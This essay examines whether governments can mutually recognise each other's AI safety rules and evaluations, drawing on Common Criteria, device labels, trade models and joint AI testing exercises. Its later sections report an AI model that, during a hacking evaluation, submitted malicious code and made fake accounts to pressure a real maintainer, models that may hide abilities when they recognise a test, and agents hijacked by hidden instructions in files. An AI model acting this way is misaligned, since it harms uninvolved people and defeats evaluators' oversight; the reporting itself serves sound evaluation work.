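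The members later added a second domain, for hardware devices with security boxes, according to the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, says Common Criteria has worked particularly well in Europe for chips and smart cards, and has improved the security of passports and bank cards.

A failure discovered in 2017 qualifies that record. Czech researchers and their colleagues found that chips from the German company Infineon generated weak encryption keys, which an attacker could break with enough computing power. Evaluators had certified some of these chips at EAL5 or above, which requires deep evaluation, but had missed the flaw. Several governments missed it too because their countries relied on the same chips. Estonia, which used them in its national identity cards, had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 cards.

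### Did trust deepen only in a smaller group?

Comparing the two arrangements suggests that a smaller membership helped countries accept certificates at higher levels. The worldwide group fell back to EAL2, while the European group went up to EAL7. But small membership alone took the Europeans only to EAL4, which the worldwide group had also recognised until 2014. They recognised higher levels only for a narrow class of products, after agreeing on how to attack them in testing, and only from certification bodies that had shown they were competent, so Spain had to wait for recognition at those levels even though it was a full member.

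Smart cards also had unusual advantages. European law required some of them to be evaluated at high levels, so manufacturers had to pay for deep evaluations even if customers didn't ask for them. Several of the leading manufacturers and laboratories were in Europe, and their experts met regularly. Eight governments probably couldn't have produced the same result for, say, office software.

The successor scheme, EUCC, is better evidence that a larger group of countries can maintain the depth of evaluation. It builds on the SOG-IS agreement but applies in all 27 EU member states. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), it replaced national schemes for the same products from February 2025, although evaluations already under way had longer to finish. Each certificate has one of two levels, "substantial" or "high", depending on how strong an attacker the laboratory simulated.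 The most demanding evaluations are still mostly for products with an agreed technical domain or profile.

Certification bodies that issue "high" certificates must undergo a peer assessment at least every five years. Assessors from elsewhere in the EU normally visit in person, examine the body's procedures, and may interview the evaluators at its laboratories about specific attacks. If the body fails to correct the problems they find, the group of national authorities can publish a negative opinion. The FDA came to trust European drug inspectors in a similar way, by watching them work.

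The EU could extend deeper recognition to 27 countries partly because they share binding law and courts. Under Article 44 of the regulation, a non-EU country needs a recognition agreement and an independent public authority that can investigate, order corrections and impose penalties that deter violations. It must also have independent accreditation, a procedure for handling newly discovered vulnerabilities, and a way for people to complain and get a remedy. Recognition at the "high" level also requires a joint system equivalent to peer assessment.

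California would not meet several of these conditions for AI today, because SB 53 does not require independent assessors and no public body in the state supervises such assessors.

This kind of certificate would also be a poor fit for a frontier model. EUCC certificates normally last up to five years, and the holder must sell a product "strictly identical" to the one that the laboratory evaluated. A developer that updates its model every few weeks would keep losing the certificate. A later European Commission amendment provides for reassessing even an unchanged product when the threats change. For an AI model, a newly discovered way around its safeguards would be an obvious reason to reassess it.

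### Labels for household devices

Governments have found recognition easier for cheap consumer products. In 2020 Singapore introduced a four-level cybersecurity label for devices such as cameras and smart speakers. The first two levels depend mainly on the manufacturer's declarations. At level three a laboratory analyses the device's software, and at level four it tries to hack the device.

Singapore signed an agreement with Finland in 2021 and one with Germany in 2022. All three countries drew on the same European standard, EN 303 645, which sets out basic precautions such as avoiding universal default passwords, giving people a way to report vulnerabilities, and keeping software up to date. The standard gave them a common list of requirements but no rule for how thoroughly to check them.

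Singapore treats a product with the Finnish label as having met level three, but one with the German label as having met only level two. Germany's cybersecurity agency issues its label after checking whether the manufacturer's declaration is plausible, without first testing the device in a laboratory. The agreements therefore let Singapore accept both labels without treating them as evidence of the same amount of checking. A further agreement with South Korea took effect in January 2025.

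These commitments are modest, since most of the labels are voluntary and a mistake may expose a family's camera but probably won't threaten a whole country. AI regulators could still use the same method. The AI Office might accept a developer's published report from California as a declaration, and an independent audit from Illinois as stronger evidence, without treating either as equivalent to a full European review.

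The United States intended to link its label, the Cyber Trust Mark, to the EU's rules. In January 2024 American and European officials agreed on a plan to work towards mutual recognition, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted the voluntary label that March. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, is binding, although most of its duties don't apply until 11 December 2027. The American label could help a manufacturer show that it met European law, but the EU could hardly let it replace duties that it didn't cover.

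The FCC had chosen the testing company UL Solutions to coordinate the American programme, but in 2025 it opened an inquiry into the company's links with China, and UL withdrew that December. Europe does not appear to have recognised the American mark since. The FCC was concerned about foreign influence, not UL's ability to test products. AI assessors with access to model weights would probably attract even more suspicion of this kind.

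### What members kept for themselves

Common Criteria does not cover the mathematical strength of encryption algorithms. Evaluators can check that a firewall encrypts its traffic as promised, but each national scheme decides which algorithms are good enough. A vendor selling encryption products to US federal agencies therefore normally needs a separate American validation of the cryptography. Governments have some reason to be careful about this, since documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened a random-number generator in an American standard. NIST dropped the generator soon afterwards.

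An AI agreement could divide the work in the same way. Regulators could accept each other's findings on whether a developer encrypts its model weights and controls access to the keys, while each kept its own list of approved algorithms. Keeping separate lists would create little extra work between the EU and the United States, whose lists overlap heavily, but more with China, which promotes its own algorithms.

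The second exclusion is for national security. Under Article 3 of the SOG-IS agreement, a government may refuse to recognise a product's certificate when it is considering the product for protecting classified information. The refusal applies "in respect of that application only", so France could reject a German-certified firewall for its defence ministry but would still have to recognise the certificate for a hospital. The worldwide arrangement has the same exclusion.

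That limit would be worth copying for AI, though it would be harder to apply. A firewall's sensitivity depends mostly on where someone installs it, but a frontier model that can help design a weapon is a security concern wherever people use it. If an AI agreement let governments withhold recognition from anything related to national security, the exception could cover most of the tests for severe harm. An exception limited to the government's own classified uses would leave much more of the agreement in force.

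Cloud computing caused the most bitter argument, because some governments wanted certificates to require protection from foreign law as well as technical security. ENISA published a draft EU certification scheme for cloud services in 2020. Later drafts proposed that providers certified at the highest level should be immune from non-European law, which in practice meant having their headquarters in Europe. The main worry was the American CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities order a provider to hand over data it stores abroad.

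France supported the condition and already had a similar one in its national scheme. The Netherlands, several other countries and American technology companies opposed it. A March 2024 draft dropped the condition and would instead have had providers disclose their location and the laws that applied to them. European companies including Airbus and OVHcloud protested. The scheme stalled, and in January 2026 the Commission proposed revising the Cybersecurity Act, the law under which it adopts such schemes. The Commission does not appear to have adopted the cloud scheme since.

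Supporters of the condition had a real concern about who controls the provider, so better testing could not have resolved this dispute. An American provider might keep intruders out more reliably than any European competitor and still fail the condition, because a US court could give it orders.

European governments could make the same objection to American AI models, and the June 2026 export-control directive against Anthropic would support it. A recognition agreement could give Europe good evidence about how an American developer protects its weights, but it could not stop the US government from giving that developer orders. If the EU's security requirements included immunity from foreign law, every American developer would fail, however good its controls were. The EU could instead require this immunity only when governments buy AI for sensitive uses, and still recognise American security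 checks for everything else.

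## Does recognition pull requirements down to the weakest?

Suppose a safety control would cost an AI developer $40 million and prevent $100 million in expected harm, $30 million of it in the developer's home country and $70 million abroad. The control is worth having, because its total benefit exceeds its cost by $60 million. But a home government that weighs the cost to its own company against the harm to its own people doesn't require the control, because the $40 million cost exceeds the $30 million domestic benefit.

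An importing country that is free to set its own rule will require the control, because the control spares it 70, which is more than the cost even if its own customers pay all of it through higher prices. The developer must then install the control or give up the market. Under full recognition, the importing country must accept the home country's rule in place of its own. The developer then sells the model there without the control, and the two countries together are 60 worse off.

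The result changes with the numbers:

| Cost | Harm prevented at home | Harm prevented abroad | Does the home government require the control? | Loss from accepting the home rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 70 | No | 60 |
| 25 | 30 | 70 | Yes | None |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | Yes | None |
| 120 | 30 | 70 | No | None |

If a control costs *c* and prevents total harm *H*, and a share *s* of that harm would fall at home, the home government fails to require a worthwhile control when *sH* < *c* < *H*. If *c* is below that range, the government has enough reason to require the control in its own interest, and if *c* is above it, the control costs more than the harm it prevents. In the last row, an importing country that ignored the cost to a foreign company might demand a control that cost 20 more than the harm it prevented, and recognition would then do some good by removing that demand.

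A shared minimum can recover part of the loss. Suppose a weaker version of the control costs 20 and prevents 50 in harm, 15 of it at home. The home government would not require this version on its own either, because the country would pay 20 for a benefit of 15. If the two countries make it a condition of recognition, they gain 30 between them, half of what the full control would bring. The importing country gains 35, so it can offer access to its market in return for the home country's agreement.

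The result then depends on where the parties set the minimum. They may settle on what the least demanding member will accept. Members of the Common Criteria arrangement lowered their general limit in 2014, though each could still demand more for its own purchases. A country that has accepted a foreign rule for its whole market does not have that option.

This way of losing protection exists only when a country accepts foreign rules, which very few recognition agreements require.

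### What the economic models find

The example leaves out competition between companies, which gives governments a further reason to be lax. In *A Comparative Institutional Analysis of Agreements on Product Standards*, Costinot (2008) modelled two identical countries, each with one firm that sells in both markets. The product comes in a clean version and a cheaper dirty one. Buyers ignore the difference because one person's purchase hardly affects total pollution. The pollution harms the country where people use the product. Each government cares about its own consumers and its own firm's profits.

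Under national treatment, a government sets one standard for everything sold in its market, including imports. It considers the pollution in that market but not the foreign firm's lost profits, so it regulates too readily. Under mutual recognition, a government sets the standard for its own firm wherever that firm sells. It considers the firm's export profits but not the pollution those exports cause abroad, so it regulates too little.

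Under Costinot's equations, national treatment and mutual recognition can lead to different requirements for the same harm. Suppose the clean version of a product adds 0.1 to the cost of each unit, on a scale where the most any buyer would pay is 1. The efficient threshold, which maximises the two governments' joint welfare, is to require the clean version once the dirty version does more than about 0.13 of harm per unit. Governments require it from about 0.10 under national treatment, but only from about 0.30 under mutual recognition, more than twice the efficient threshold. Above 0.30 the two systems give the same result, because the harm at home is enough to justify the requirement.

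The finding that national treatment makes requirements too strict is fairly robust to changes in the model. The finding that recognition makes them too lax depends on governments being willing to sacrifice their own consumers' welfare for their firms' profits. Costinot notes that welfare-minded governments might not make that trade when firms compete on price instead of quantity, but politicians who give company profits enough weight still would. Shared "essential requirements", like those the EU combines with recognition, reduce the problem, but governments still have the same incentive to be lax on anything the requirements don't cover.

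*The "New" Economics of Trade Agreements* (Grossman, McCalman and Staiger, 2021) is more favourable to recognition. In its model, firms adapt products to local tastes, and their fixed costs rise with the difference between versions. If a product affects only its buyer, firms choose its features efficiently, and the danger is that governments will use regulation to lure firms away from other countries. Mutual recognition can prevent this, but national treatment is not enough. If a product's features harm or benefit other people, an efficient agreement has to coordinate the regulations in detail.

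The cost structure in this economic model fits AI well, since maintaining a separate AI model for each country would be very expensive. But its favorable conclusion about recognition applies to features that mainly affect the buyer, such as the tone of a chatbot's answers. It doesn't cover an AI model that helps someone make a pathogen, because that harms people who never bought the AI model.

Both of these models compare fixed trading rules. In *The Political Economy of International Regulatory Cooperation*, Maggi and Ossa (2023) asked what happens when governments negotiate the regulations themselves under pressure from industry. The outcome depends on whether producers in different countries want the same thing. If a country loosens a standard for cars sold there, domestic and foreign carmakers both benefit, so both lobby for looser standards. With rules on factories, each country's producers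 want loose rules at home and tight ones for their foreign competitors, so their lobbying partly cancels out.

When lobbies are strong, agreements on product standards therefore deregulate too much, while agreements on production processes tighten the rules and improve welfare. The working-paper version by Maggi and Ossa (2020), *Are Trade Agreements Good For You?*, finds that agreements on processes can also reduce welfare, but only when lobbies are of middling strength. When lobbies are strong, foreign ownership of producers shrinks the gains from agreements on processes, because governments acting alone then set process rules closer to the efficient level.

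Negotiating over the security of model weights may not be safer than negotiating over what models may say, even though security is a matter of process. The process rules in Maggi and Ossa's model are those a government imposes on factories in its own territory. Maggi and Ossa set aside rules that restrict the sale of a product because of how a foreign company made it, and the EU's security duties for American developers are of that kind. These duties apply to every developer selling in Europe, so all of them would gain if the EU relaxed the duties. Their lobbies would probably work together, as carmakers do over product standards.

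### How well do the assumptions fit AI?

Maggi and Ossa assume many small countries and perfect competition. In their model, no single country's product standard affects what producers earn, so producers have little reason to lobby over it until an international negotiation begins. In AI, a few firms supply many countries and the EU is a large market, so developers already lobby over individual laws, as OpenAI did in California. An agreement would give them another opportunity to lobby, but being able to concentrate their efforts on one text might matter more.

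Costinot assumes that two countries export to each other, whereas frontier models mostly flow from the United States to Europe. Europe has Mistral, but most leading developers are American. If each side accepted the other's rules, American officials would decide how safe most frontier models used in Europe had to be, while European officials would have little say over models used in America. Costinot finds that a country prefers national treatment when its partner is less inclined to regulate than it is, because recognition would admit the partner's cheaper, more harmful products.

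The models also mostly treat harm as local. The United States has about 4% of the world's people. If harm from an American AI model fell evenly across the world's population, a government that counted only harm to its own residents would require a control only if it cost less than 4% of the harm it prevented. It would require a $50 million control that prevented $5 billion in expected harm, since the American share of that harm would be $200 million, but it would not require a $500 million control that prevented the same harm, although the world would be $4.5 billion better off with it.

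The real American share is probably larger than 4%, because American companies and infrastructure are attractive targets and a pathogen released in Lyon could reach Los Angeles. Costinot points out that when harm crosses borders, recognition gives the home government some reason to take that harm into account, because its standard then applies in both markets. The home country may therefore have the best incentives to guard against the worst catastrophes, provided it believes they could happen. Expensive precautions against harm that stays abroad, such as fraud in a language few Americans speak, are more likely to be weakened.

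### Strict markets can pull others up

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel describes cases in which trade made rules stricter. Carmakers that wanted to sell in California had to meet its tough emissions limits. German manufacturers that had already built cleaner cars for the American market had reason to support stricter rules in Europe, where the change would cost them less than it would cost their competitors. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford makes a similar argument about the EU. A jurisdiction with a large market can spread its rules abroad without a treaty if it has capable regulators and the political will for strict rules, and if it regulates something that can't easily move away, such as sales to its own consumers. Companies must also find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to make separate versions.

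Frontier models meet the last condition only in part. A developer can't easily secure its weights in Europe and leave the same weights exposed to theft in California. But it can switch on an extra filter for European users only, or launch in Europe later. Meta withheld a multimodal Llama model from the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation.

Maggi and Mrázová, in *Harmonization...What Else?*, modelled firms that face fixed costs when national rules differ. They found that rules can become the same without any agreement and that the result may be inefficient, so an agreement might sometimes do more good by preserving differences.

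Vogel and Bradford's evidence, often cited against fears of a race to the bottom, bears only indirectly on full recognition. California could make carmakers build cleaner cars because it could keep dirtier ones out. In the opening example, the importing country's rule would lead a developer with a single worldwide model to install the control everywhere, which would spare the home country 30 as well. If the importing country recognised the home rule, both populations would lose that protection. An agreement that kept the importing country's rules and accepted foreign certificates of compliance with them would preserve the upward pull.

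### The American states

The American state laws show some movement towards stricter requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, a law firm's client alert, reports that Illinois closely followed the definitions and thresholds of California and New York. Illinois also added annual independent audits. It gave developers 72 hours to report most critical incidents, where California allows 15 days, and required large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates for the employees who use it. An audit of a developer's whole safety programme will also protect Californians, though their own state doesn't require one.

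Copying also weakened requirements, since New York gave up outside checks and moved closer to California's law. It is unclear whether market pressure explains any of this. Legislators may have borrowed California's text because a governor had already signed it after months of industry lobbying.

Illinois could add audits because it had not promised to accept compliance with California's law. Its unsuccessful liability bill, SB 3444, would have accepted compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework. If the legislature had put that clause into SB 315, a developer could have argued that following California's law was enough in Illinois, and the audit requirement might have had little effect.

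*EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, sees a wider convergence. At a meeting of G20 ministers, she said the differences between the EU and the United States "are not so big when we look at it in practice". In her account, Europe regulates in advance, while the United States reaches similar protections through state laws and court cases. One of Stan's American examples is a settlement in which Meta agreed to limit teenagers' use of Instagram and Facebook. That may match European policy on children, but it is little evidence of whether developers secure their model weights. At the same meeting, the US government launched the Carolina Principles, which urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators.

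It is also hard to tell influence from coincidence. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, Constantin (2026) observes that much of what Amodei described was already binding in the EU, and that Amodei's post never mentions Europe. European law may have shaped his proposal anyway, or he may have arrived at it by watching Anthropic's own models.

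### The EU's own retreat

The upward pull also requires the strict market to keep its requirements in place. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delays many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Companies whose software sorts job applications or serves other listed high-risk uses now have until 2 December 2027, 16 months longer than before. For AI in products such as medical devices, the duties begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

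The regulation also softened a general duty to make sure that staff understand AI, so companies must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge but don't have to guarantee any particular level. But it added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, with some exceptions for systems that have adequate safeguards.

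The stated reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. This is plausible, since companies can hardly follow unfinished standards, but the delay still leaves people without the intended protection for longer. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry found the EU's wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues from the deregulatory side that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time.

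The Omnibus is weak evidence that recognition lowers standards, because the EU did not accept any foreign rule. It does show that a strict jurisdiction can loosen its rules on its own, which is a problem for anyone relying on the Brussels effect. However, Constantin notes that the duties for frontier models with systemic risk did not change over the summer.

The Omnibus also contains its own recognition clause, which covers AI products, such as medical devices, that fall under both the AI Act and older EU product laws. New Article 2(13) lets the Commission switch off particular AI Act duties for these products, but only where the product law gives "an equivalent or higher level of protection" and the change does not reduce the act's overall level of protection. The Commission must specify the products and duties by August 2027. The clause guards against the loss in the opening example because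 the substitute rule must be at least as protective. Such a clause is easier to operate inside the EU, where the same institutions write both sets of rules and can correct a mistake in either.

### When manufacturers choose their assessors

Standards can also fall while the rules stay the same. If a country accepts certificates from competing assessors, and companies choose and pay their own assessor, an assessor may win business by being easy to satisfy. Every country that accepts the certificates then depends on the weakest assessor.

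The most notorious failure of such a system involved breast implants. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) recounts how Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. TÜV Rheinland's approval allowed PIP to sell its implants throughout the EU. For years PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical grade it had declared. French authorities discovered this in 2010, after surgeons had given the implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. PIP collapsed, so many victims sued TÜV Rheinland instead.

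One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, received her implants in Germany in 2008. Her case led to a 2017 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on what a notified body had to do under the law at the time. According to Scottish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*, the court found no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine the devices or check the manufacturer's business records. But a notified body had to act if it had evidence that a device might not comply. PIP's fraud depended on hiding such evidence, which is much easier when an assessor announces its visits.

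Whether TÜV Rheinland had to compensate victims depended on national law. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a French commercial court found the company liable in 2013, while German courts had until then rejected such claims. The certificate was valid across the EU, but a victim's chance of compensation varied by country. The threat of lawsuits is a poor safeguard if assessors face it in only some of the countries where their certificates are valid.

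The evidence does not support the claim, sometimes made, that PIP shopped for a lenient assessor. PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, but nothing suggests it did so because the firm was lax. TÜV Rheinland was a large, established company, and PIP deceived it. A 2012 undercover investigation by the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* is more direct evidence of shopping. Journalists posing as the makers of an invented hip implant, modelled on one that had failed, found notified bodies that seemed willing to approve it.

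A developer can benefit from a choice of assessors even if none of them is lenient. Suppose each assessor has a 10% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model. If their mistakes are independent and the developer can try five assessors without disclosing failures, its chance of getting a certificate is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

Defenders of the system reply that the EU tightened its supervision of assessors afterwards. Mezher (2017) writes in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the PIP case heavily influenced the revision of EU device law. Since 2013, experts from the Commission and other member states have joined national authorities in assessing notified bodies. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 requires unannounced audits of manufacturers at least once every five years. To address the case of a developer who tries five assessors, it also bars manufacturers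 from applying to more than one notified body at a time for the same assessment and makes them disclose earlier refusals.

These changes address the failures of the old system well, but they came after the harm. They also slowed certification, because fewer notified bodies qualified under the new rules and those that did could not keep up with the work. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates, so that hospitals would not run short of them.

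AI assessors will face similar pressures. Developers will hire their own auditors under the Illinois law, and the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain a licensed assessor. A notified body with hundreds of clients can afford to lose one, but an assessor that earned equal fees from four frontier developers would lose a quarter of its income if one left after a bad report. However, with so few developers, a regulator could send an observer to every assessment, which no medical-device authority could do.

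## Can one country rely on another's tests of an AI model?

The most limited form of recognition is to accept another country's test data. Even that assumes two competent laboratories would get roughly the same result from the same model. When three governments tested the same model in 2024, their scores on school mathematics differed by more than five percentage points because of their own software.

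Institutes from nine countries and the EU have worked on the problem since November 2024 through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

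### How an evaluation produces a score

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network. The evaluator might build a simulated network, hide a short piece of text in it, and give the model instructions, a command line and a limit on how much text it can produce. The model succeeds if it finds the hidden text, and its score is the share of successes over many attempts at dozens of such tasks. Other evaluations measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, or whether novices who use it do better at a dangerous task than novices with only a search engine.

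The number of attempts allowed can greatly change a test's result. A model that succeeds at a task in 5% of tries has about a 92% chance of passing (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) if the evaluator allows 50 tries and counts a single success as a pass. The 5% figure applies to a casual user, and the 92% figure to an attacker who can easily keep trying.

The evaluator's access to the model matters just as much. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch what gets through, so a laboratory that can use only the public version mostly measures refusals. The UK's AI Security Institute disables some of these filters when it tests for dangerous abilities, according to its *Incident Report*. A laboratory with that access might correctly find that a model can write a working attack, while one without it might correctly find that the model declines to try.

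NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's first guidance document, notes that different companies may host the same model with different capabilities, for example because one of them has compressed it to save money. Results also depend on how long the evaluator spends finding instructions that suit the model. NAAIMES wants evaluators to grade every model by the same criteria but lets the instructions vary, because badly chosen instructions reveal little about what a model could do. Evaluators should refine their instructions on one set of tasks and report results from another, so that they don't score the model on tasks they used to improve the instructions.

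This flexibility makes laboratories' results harder to compare, because the laboratory that tries hardest to find instructions that work will tend to rate the same model as most dangerous. For severe risks, its result is usually the one to trust, since attackers will also look for such instructions.

### The joint testing exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) ran its first testing exercise just before its founding meeting. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download. One test consisted of school mathematics problems. Another checked whether the model would make up answers to questions when the answers were not in a given text.

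| Institute | Mathematics | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (89.9% before correction) | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

The institutes found the cause of the gap in mathematics scores only after they had shared their code and read each other's transcripts. The model worked through each problem in writing, and a program then extracted the final answer from the text. The institutes' programs did this differently and set different limits on the length of the model's output. If Singapore had sent the others only its score of 89.9%, they could not have known that anything was wrong.

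In the reading comprehension test, there was no error to correct. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent longer improving their instructions, while the other two teams kept theirs basic. If a law had set a danger threshold at a score of 80, the model would have crossed it in the American test but not in the British one.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise in full. Singapore led tests of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK also took part. The prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick the models into ignoring their safeguards. On average, human graders found 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's.

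Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English. When tested with the tricks, at least one of the two models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, though, both models did worse in English than in some other languages. An English-language test is therefore an unreliable guide to how a model will respond in Korean, and may make its safeguards look stronger or weaker than they are.

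Grading caused further differences. An AI model graded the answers, and people then checked them. The two disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. The AI judge often passed an answer that opened with a warning but gave the harmful information anyway. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), research for Canada's AI safety institute, suggests that such disagreements follow no steady pattern, so a regulator may not be able to correct for them with a fixed adjustment.

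Sometimes the right answer depended on national law. One prompt was meant to test whether the models would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. In Britain it lasts until the end of 2035, so the same answer could pass in Canada but fail in Britain. Tests for the most severe harms mostly avoid this problem, because no country wants a chatbot to explain how to make nerve gas.

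The third exercise, in July 2025, had the same nine participants and tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. One agent behaved safely in 46% of tasks on average and the other in 23%. Two AI judges disagreed with human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language.

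A good result did not always mean that an agent was safe. When a web page or file contained hidden malicious instructions, the agents seemed harder to hijack in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team thought this was because the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking part of the tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They changed one setting at a time on two open models. The choice of task set mattered most, while taking away a tool or rewording the instructions made little difference. About half of the tasks in the easier set were ones that a model solved on some attempts and failed on others, so a single attempt would have been close to a coin toss. Five attempts removed most of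 the uncertainty that ten did.

Doubling the limit on text barely helped either model. This may not hold for stronger models, and NAAIMES cites later British work in which higher limits raised success rates in hacking tasks.

Problems with the tests caused some of the failures. A keyword search found signs of technical problems in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task required the models to open a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py". A laboratory that reported only the final score would have made both models look less capable than they were.

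The United States is not among the listed participants in the second and third exercises, though it remains a member and hosted the network's December 2025 meeting, according to NIST. Its closest work has been with Britain. ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards* reported that, under a 2024 memorandum, the two countries' institutes planned at least one joint test and considered exchanging staff. Late that year, the institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They ran separate, complementary tests, which covered more risks than either institute could have alone but gave little evidence of whether their results would have agreed on the same test.

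The network does not appear to have held a joint testing exercise in 2026. Its main product this year is the guidance on automated evaluation, which members discussed in Seoul in July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance does not cover tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, or studies of whether a model helps novices, which are among the most informative tests for severe harm. Members intend to work on agents next.

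### How other laboratories earn foreign trust

A food importer in Rotterdam can rely on a Brazilian laboratory's pesticide test without knowing anything about the laboratory. The international standard ISO/IEC 17025 requires testing laboratories to validate their methods, calibrate their equipment, estimate the uncertainty of their results and resist pressure from customers. A national accreditation body checks that a laboratory does this and accredits it for particular tests, such as measuring lead in water. Under an arrangement that the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) set up in 2000, accreditation bodies assess one another and agree to treat each other's accredited laboratories as equally reliable. Governments still decide whether to accept the results.

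Laboratories also have to prove themselves on identical samples. An organiser might divide a batch of water into bottles, post them to the laboratories and score each result as

z = (*x* − *X*) / σ

where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the accepted value and σ is the spread the organiser considers tolerable. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a score of 3 or more in either direction means that the laboratory has to find out what went wrong. If the water contains 10 micrograms of lead per litre and σ is 0.5, a laboratory that reports 10.6 scores 1.2 and passes, while one that reports 11.8 scores 3.6 and fails.

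The 2024 pilot came close to this. If the accepted mathematics score were 96% and σ were one percentage point, Singapore's first result would have scored −6.1 and its corrected result 0.2. Open models work very well as samples because every laboratory can download an exact copy.

AI evaluators lack most of the rest of this system. Chemists can prepare water with a known amount of lead, but nobody can do the same for a model's ability to plan a biological attack. Laboratories could compare results, but there is no regular programme for doing so, and they might all have missed the same ability. Tests also go out of date quickly, because they can't distinguish between models once most score near 100%. Accreditation bodies would struggle to find assessors who understand the work. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science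 and the independence of outside evaluators.

Accreditation may not be enough for one country to rely on another's tests when the results depend on the tester's ingenuity. Common Criteria laboratories normally need accreditation, but governments still lost confidence in some of each other's deeper evaluations.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas water contains the same amount of lead whether or not anyone is testing it. The model could hide a dangerous ability by failing the test on purpose.

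During a hacking evaluation by the UK institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 test runs.

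In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation for the UK institute. The model often reasoned, on bad grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as evidence of a problem even when the model believed that nothing was real. Otherwise a developer could dismiss almost any bad result by pointing to a line in which the model called the situation a test.

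Good results are harder to interpret. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that, in the institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The newer models may be safer, or they may have behaved well because they recognised the test, and the attack rate alone is not enough to tell which.

Two equally skilled laboratories could therefore disagree because one had built a more convincing simulation. NAAIMES tells evaluators to report any sign in a model's output that it has recognised a test, but warns that a model may recognise one without any such sign. A foreign regulator that received only a pass or a fail would not learn even about the signs that did appear.

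### Updates, classified tests and company secrets

A test result applies to one version of a model with one set of tools and filters. A laboratory can record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights to detect later changes to them. But the fingerprint would stay the same if the developer removed a filter or gave the model a new tool, and either change could make the model more dangerous.

Repeating part of the test after each update would catch large changes but could miss small ones. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's AI safety institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 74% to 89%, so a new version that scored 87% might be no more capable than the old one.

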